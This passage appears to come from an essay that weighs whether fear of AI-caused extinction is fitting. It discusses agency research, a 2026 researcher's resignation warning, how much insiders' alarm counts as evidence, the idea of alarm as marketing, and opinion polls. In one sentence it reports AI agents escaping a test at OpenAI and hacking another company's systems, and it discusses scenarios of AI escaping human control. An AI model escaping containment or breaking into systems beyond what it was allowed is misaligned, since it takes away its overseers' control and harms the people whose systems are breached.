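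Others say they have gained something. One commenter on her essay often feels isolated and hopeless when thinking about the danger, but says it is a comfort to know others face it too, and that belonging to a community working on it "pushes me to do more". A father who lectures about global catastrophes wrote that the risk to his two-year-old son doesn't bother him much, and that knowing about it makes him more grateful for their time together. His son had spent his first weeks in intensive care, with worse odds than he has now. All these reports are anecdotal, and people who can't bear the subject are unlikely to read an essay about it and comment.

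The father also argues that worry is never necessary, because either you can do something about a danger or you can't. But worry may prompt someone to act when she can, and when she can't, it may still fit the danger, as it does in Fritz's surgery case.

### Fear and the sense that one can act

Kurth and Pihkala, in *Fear, Pathology, and Feelings of Agency*, try to explain why fear of environmental disaster moves some people to act and makes others ill or passive. They think much depends on a person's *feeling of agency*, her sense that she can deal with the threats she faces. Fear tends to weaken this feeling, because it presents something she cares about as in immediate danger. The fear may help her if she still feels able to cope, but if she stops feeling that way, she finds it harder to turn her fear into useful action, and the fear grows.

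Kurth and Pihkala give the example of a mother of three children with special needs during the 2017 floods in New South Wales. When she finally got through to the emergency service, she learned that her house would collapse and that nobody was coming to help. Her fear grew as she felt more helpless. Her story is one person's account, but they also draw on several kinds of research.

Some of the evidence concerns campaigns that frighten people to make them careful. An advertisement that shows a drunk-driving crash tends to work best if it also shows how to avoid one, for instance by picturing somebody calling a taxi. Climate change campaigns seem to work similarly. This evidence is directly about behaviour, but calling a taxi is a cheap and reliable way to avoid driving drunk, and nobody can offer the public anything comparable against extinction.

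In other research on survivors of war, torture, domestic violence and natural disasters, fear for their safety and feelings of helplessness predict post-traumatic stress and depression better than the objective severity of what happened to them. Kurth and Pihkala acknowledge that these findings are correlational. A person who becomes ill might also remember having felt more helpless than she did at the time. But treatments that restore a sense of control seem to help survivors, which makes it more likely that helplessness is part of the cause.

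In laboratory experiments, volunteers who expected a painful shock had a weaker sense that they were causing the results of their own actions. This supports the claim that fear reduces the feeling of agency, but the experiments tested simple physical actions, which are very different from a career. Interviews with 50 young environmental activists found that fear and anxiety stopped them from acting when they also felt overwhelmed. The interviews are closer to the case of AI, but they rely on the activists' explanations of their own behaviour, which may be mistaken.

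None of this research is about AI, but it fits Greenberg's finding that some respondents became less anxious once they started working on the problem. A couple of them complained that the questionnaire had no option for saying the work had *improved* their mental health. But people whose anxiety got worse after they started may have left, so this is weak evidence that the work itself helps.

If Kurth and Pihkala are right, Hutchinson has a practical reason to let her judgement about humanity guide her work, rather than her fear for her son. Suppose her career lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800 lives in expectation, which is a great deal for one person to achieve. But it lowers her son's risk of dying by only about as much as a two-year-old boy ordinarily faces in five hours. If she measured her work by how much safer it made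 him, she would feel almost powerless, and fear seems to do the most harm when people feel that way.

A feeling of agency can also be false. One of Hutchinson's friends expects AI to arrive soon and thinks doom is very likely, and she keeps herself calm and working by deliberately thinking "we will win". This may be good for her, as long as she doesn't believe it when deciding which plan is safest. A more accurate thought, such as "I can do my job well, and it might help", would protect her judgement better, though it may calm her less at night.

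Kurth and Pihkala are more favourable to fear than Hutchinson is. They reject the view that teachers should protect children from frightening facts about the climate, and follow Aristotle in holding that a courageous person still feels fear and learns to act well with it. They recommend that people overwhelmed by fear find ways to calm it, such as breathing exercises and talking to people they trust. For people who aren't afraid when they should be, they recommend frightening information together with something to do about it. So Hutchinson's permission to look away suits people like her, who have already looked and can't bear much more, but is poor advice for someone who puts extinction at 10% and has never tried to imagine it.

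Looking away makes it harder even for Hutchinson to set priorities. She has hardly let herself consider whether AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale, because she can't tolerate the thought of her son suffering without end. Such an outcome might be worse than extinction, and anyone deciding which dangers deserve the most effort needs some idea of how likely it is. If she can't investigate it herself, she can ask a colleague who finds it easier to think about, and be prepared to change her plans depending on the answer.

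## The public alarm of September 2026

Hutchinson was writing for people who already shared her beliefs about AI. The same fear reached the general public on 8 September 2026 when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

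Coxon had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. His thread, most of which appears in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly and so felt they had to reach superintelligence first. He added that senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

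Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

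Neither Coxon nor Hubinger thought existing AI could cause extinction. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon telling CNN that current models could at worst perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

Politicians responded at once. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Amodei soon published an essay in favour of slowing AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, which President Trump rejected because he wanted America to lead the race, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

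Other insiders had said much the same before and attracted far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg thinks the public had become more receptive by September, partly because many Americans were angry about data centres near their homes. He also suggests an *availability cascade*, the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein's term for a process in which people repeat a claim because hearing it often makes it seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

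### When another person's fear is evidence

Someone's fear is evidence of danger only if they are more likely to feel it when the danger is real than when it isn't. A passenger who sees a flight attendant turn pale during turbulence has a reason to worry, because the attendant is usually calm in rough air and her fear suggests that something is different this time. The passenger learns almost nothing from a man who has gripped his armrest since take-off, because he would be afraid on any flight.

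Her fear is more likely to meet that standard if she knows something relevant and isn't afraid only because other people are. It also helps if she loses something by expressing it, since she is then less likely to be pretending.

Coxon and Hubinger know things that outsiders don't, such as how quickly the models are improving and what their colleagues say to one another. Hubinger works on AI safety, so when he writes that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, he is probably right. But nobody has worked with a superintelligence, so he can't have observed whether one would kill everyone. His statement about the missing plan is therefore better evidence than his 10% estimate. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what it would do as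 the pressure grew.

A bigger problem is that the researchers may not have reached their views independently. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and that a researcher is three times as likely to be alarmed if it is real as if it isn't. Hearing from one alarmed researcher should raise her estimate to about 14%. Hearing from two who reached their views separately should raise it to 32%, and from three, to 59%. If the second and third are only repeating the first, she should stay at 14%.

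Researchers at Anthropic may share an assumption even though they don't merely repeat one another, for instance that a system able to improve itself would soon escape human control. Suppose that, even if AI is safe, there is a 20% chance that a shared mistaken assumption alarms everyone at the company. Then company-wide alarm is at most five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and even a thousand frightened employees could not raise the woman's credence above 21%. These figures are invented, but some limit of this kind applies to any group of colleagues.

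Coxon's account suggests that people's views of the risk are related to where they work. He says people at Anthropic understand the stakes and many at OpenAI don't, although the two companies build similar systems. If he is right, something besides technical knowledge explains the difference. Perhaps people who already worry about AI prefer to work at Anthropic, or perhaps they learn to worry after they join. OpenAI's staff may also have learned not to worry. A warning from a fourth person at Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence than a first warning from a group that doesn't share Anthropic's assumptions.

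The journalists William Broad and Cade Metz raise a related doubt in *AI could possibly end humanity*. They write that many people in the industry believed in the risk before the technology had shown its power. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and knew the effective altruism movement at Oxford, told them that too many thinkers interpret everything in light of a story they have been telling for more than a decade. A belief that came before the evidence can't have been a response to it. But the story included a prediction that AI would become very capable, and people who made it early deserve some credit. Their prediction that everyone will die has not yet had comparable success.

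Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November he called them "blood money" but said he liked money, and people mocked him online. A few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people have given up far more for religions that contradict one another.

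When a researcher has already given a probability, her fear is mainly evidence that she means it. Coxon's claim that colleagues express fear in private would be useful evidence of their sincerity, because people have less to gain by performing for their friends. But readers have only his word for it, and his own fear may make him quick to notice fear in others. Hubinger wrote that he was worried about superintelligence, but "worried" can describe a judgement as well as a feeling. Nobody could infer from even a colleague's sincere terror whether she thought the chance was 1% or 50%, because people's fear of a shock varied little with its probability.

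### Alarm as advertising

Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. He argues that companies worth this much have to be selling extraordinarily powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the human race. He reasons that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He thinks Coxon and Amodei are contributing to the sales pitch whether or not they intend to.

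Later events are at least compatible with this. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while Coxon spoke to reporters outside its headquarters and protesters there called for a ban on AI that builds its own successors. Investors evidently weren't put off, but they might have bought the shares either because the warnings impressed them or because they didn't believe the warnings.

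Hubinger's reply would also be odd as advertising, because a company that wanted to seem both powerful and trustworthy would hardly have an employee say that it lacks a plan. The computer scientist Cal Newport heard a threat rather than a sales pitch, judging by the title of his piece, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

The marketing argument doesn't undermine the fear or the probability of extinction, and Serazio himself allows that the risks can be real. Heart disease kills people even though drug companies profit from the fear of it. But a warning is weaker evidence when the person giving it profits from it, so anyone who believes in the danger only because chief executives say so should lower their estimate of the risk. The argument has little force against warnings from people who don't sell AI.

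### Charismatic threats

Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça offer a different explanation of the fear in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025). They apply the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma, the quality that makes people treat a leader as if he had superhuman powers, to ways the world might end. Their main example is Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They compare it to the Siberian tiger, which gets far more public sympathy than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

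They think this matters because people have what the psychologist Elke Weber calls a "finite pool of worry". Someone who worries more about superintelligence will worry less about something else, and Agar and Vilaça fear that it will be climate change, which has no villain. They call a cause of increased worry *intrinsic* if it involves new evidence about the threat, such as a report of faster warming, and *extrinsic* if it doesn't, such as a film about the climate with attractive actors.

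This argument concerns the size of the fear, and Agar and Vilaça say they don't assess how likely an unfriendly superintelligence is. They therefore can't show that people worry too much about it, only that films could have this effect. Film imagery may also have the opposite effect, since a person who associates AI with Skynet may find the danger easier to dismiss. When Carlsmith tried to picture the danger, he got only "whirling knives", an image too silly to frighten him.

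Agar and Vilaça's one point about the danger itself is that a language model is unlikely to learn America's nuclear launch codes from its training text, because nobody posts them on Reddit. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks a chatbot might start a war tomorrow. It is less reassuring about the AI agents that escaped from a test at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked into another company's systems, since a system that can break into computers isn't limited to the information in its training text.

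Their distinction helps in judging whether the alarm in September was a panic. Coxon's post contained evidence about what people who build AI believe, but almost no new evidence about AI itself. Hubinger's reply added the admission about the missing plan. The most worrying new fact about the machines was the July attack, and anyone who became more worried then had an intrinsic cause. Someone who heard about the attack in July and felt nothing, then lay awake after reading Coxon, was responding mostly to how the danger was described, which is an extrinsic cause. In the panics that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, concern usually rises without any sudden change in the danger. September was different because people had learned something new about the danger two months earlier. Agar and Vilaça also accept that an extrinsic cause can bring worry closer to the right level, as the post may have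 done if people had been too calm since July.

### Failed predictions of doom

The philosopher Michael Huemer appeals to the long record of failed doom predictions. In 1910, for example, people feared what would happen when the Earth passed through the tail of Halley's Comet, but it passed through without harm. Such cases show how readily people foresee doom when none is coming. If every generation has sincere prophets of doom, we should expect some now whether or not AI is dangerous, so their alarm is little evidence that it is.

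But nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would contain only failures even if some of the warnings had been well founded. A warning that gives a 10% chance of disaster also hasn't failed just because no disaster follows. If ten independent warnings each correctly gave a 10% chance, there would be about a 35% chance that none of the disasters happened. With fifty warnings, that chance falls to about 0.5%, so a long enough record of such warnings with no disaster would count heavily against the people who made them. Most of the famous prophets were certain, however, and Robins's point that few of them were leading experts warning about their own field still holds.

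Past false alarms give people a reason to lower their estimate of the risk if they took it on trust from those warning of extinction. They are a much weaker reason for someone who has worked through the argument that people couldn't control a machine more capable than themselves, because a scare over a comet's tail doesn't show which step of that argument is wrong. Unless she comes to think extinction is less likely, her fear is no less fitting than before.

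### Etzioni's and Ball's reasons for calm

Oren Etzioni, the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who teaches at the University of Washington, disputes the probability. "We are very far away," he told Broad and Metz. He said that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions of people, he would worry about the virus, "no contest".

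If Etzioni is right about the distance, the chance of extinction within a decade is much lower than Hubinger thinks, and fear for oneself should shrink accordingly, though fear for one's grandchildren needn't shrink as much. Coxon agrees with him about existing models, so they disagree about how long it will take to build a system that could kill everyone, and evidence about the pace of progress could settle that. The comparison with a virus is weaker, because it concerns millions of deaths, not extinction, and because some experts fear that AI will help people make the virus. Broad and Metz mention that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over a century. In the same book, he put the chance from AI at one in ten.

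James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones, especially those they don't understand or control. This is a reason to distrust the strength of one's fear, but it doesn't change how likely the harm is. It is also a reason to distrust calm about familiar risks, which may one day include AI.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the public has been deferring to the wrong people. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation started a political scramble, and that journalists hardly asked why anyone should trust Coxon and Hubinger on the subject. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable, the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball argues that technology companies have spent years promoting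 the myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the men now believe it themselves. He says the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the numbers.

His complaint about deference is a good one, since knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone an authority on the fate of humanity. But by his own account the argument doesn't address the probability, so it doesn't fully support his title. It undermines fear only in people who are afraid because an insider told them to be. His claim that the industry imposed the story is also hard to reconcile with the story's history. Ball mentions Bostrom and Stephen Hawking among those who gave earlier warnings, and neither worked for an AI company. Korman traces the same story to a subculture at Oxford. The story's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, just as Hanson's theory about the fear of outsiders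 didn't.

### Polls on belief and alarm

Long before Coxon resigned, many Americans said they believed in the danger. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled them about it in October 2025, and The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll from the early summer of 2026. Three more polls followed his resignation. The Blaze reports one conducted for Politico, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes one by Reuters/Ipsos, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the third.

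| Poll | People asked | Views on the danger | Priorities and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | 53% called it likely that AI will destroy humanity | – |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% called extinction from AI likely | 6% put AI among their top two issues |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one | 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue |
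| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | 73% worried that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm | 55% said slowing down would be good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | – | 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 86% supported independent safety standards |

In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters called extinction likely but didn't put AI among their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who called it likely. They seem to resemble the calm person, except that "likely" suggests a much higher probability than her 10%. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, says the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The report's title goes too far in saying these voters "don't care", because a voter can name only two top issues, and someone who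 chooses the cost of living and healthcare may still be frightened of AI. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 38% were very concerned about being able to afford groceries.

Another explanation for their calm is that many of these people don't quite believe what they told the pollster. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' surveys put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. That is hard to reconcile with 53% calling destruction by AI likely. As reported in the news, the Yahoo/YouGov question set no deadline, and ticking "likely" takes less thought than choosing a number.

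Polls that ask about concern are harder still to interpret. A contributor to the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that such questions leave it unclear how probable respondents think extinction is. One person may say she is very concerned because she thinks extinction is likely, and another because it would be dreadful even if it is unlikely. The answers also depend on the options offered. In an earlier survey, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, but only 14% were very concerned.

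Coxon's post seems to have changed what people talked about more than what they thought. Reuters/Ipsos found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. But the share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could easily be chance. Agar and Vilaça's theory implies that fear of AI should have been crowding out other worries, but only 6% of people ranked AI among their top issues in June, so it can't have crowded out much at that point.

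Political allegiance affects how people respond to warnings about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, and that the later figures are 61% and 44%. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, tested a message that people should worry because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Both groups had access to the same evidence about AI, so at least one of them must be responding partly to something else, such as how much they trust the speakers. The gap doesn't show which group is right, and it doesn't appear in every poll. Politico found that 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

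Engagious also found that people supported its six proposed policies, which included a "kill switch" for AI, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This favours the view that people can respond appropriately to a danger without feeling afraid, although supporting a policy in a survey takes no effort. Supporters may also have had other dangers in mind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that more Americans worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether.

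### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) tried to find out what happens when people hear at length the case that AI could cause human extinction, which polls of the general public can't show. They studied the audience at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

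The survey used AI Impacts' question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but with the added assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people didn't change their answer, and those more familiar with the arguments were less likely to raise theirs.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
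|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so they were not typical of the public. The assumption that companies would be unimpeded probably raised their estimates too. Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, was the speaker, so the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him, though the survey was anonymous. The newcomers' 60% was nine people, and the experts' 20% was two.

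The newcomers may have changed their estimates because they heard good arguments for the first time, or because an able speaker impressed them. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, which is a lot for an hour spent mainly with one side's leading advocate. One might expect people who have just discovered a difficult subject to feel less sure of their answers. The experts started with much the same estimates as everyone else, so they were hardly sceptics. They had presumably heard Soares's arguments before, and people who have already taken an argument into account have no reason to change their estimates when they hear it again, whether it is good or bad. To find out what the newcomers had learned, Kestin and Soares would have to ask them again after an equally able speaker had argued the other side.
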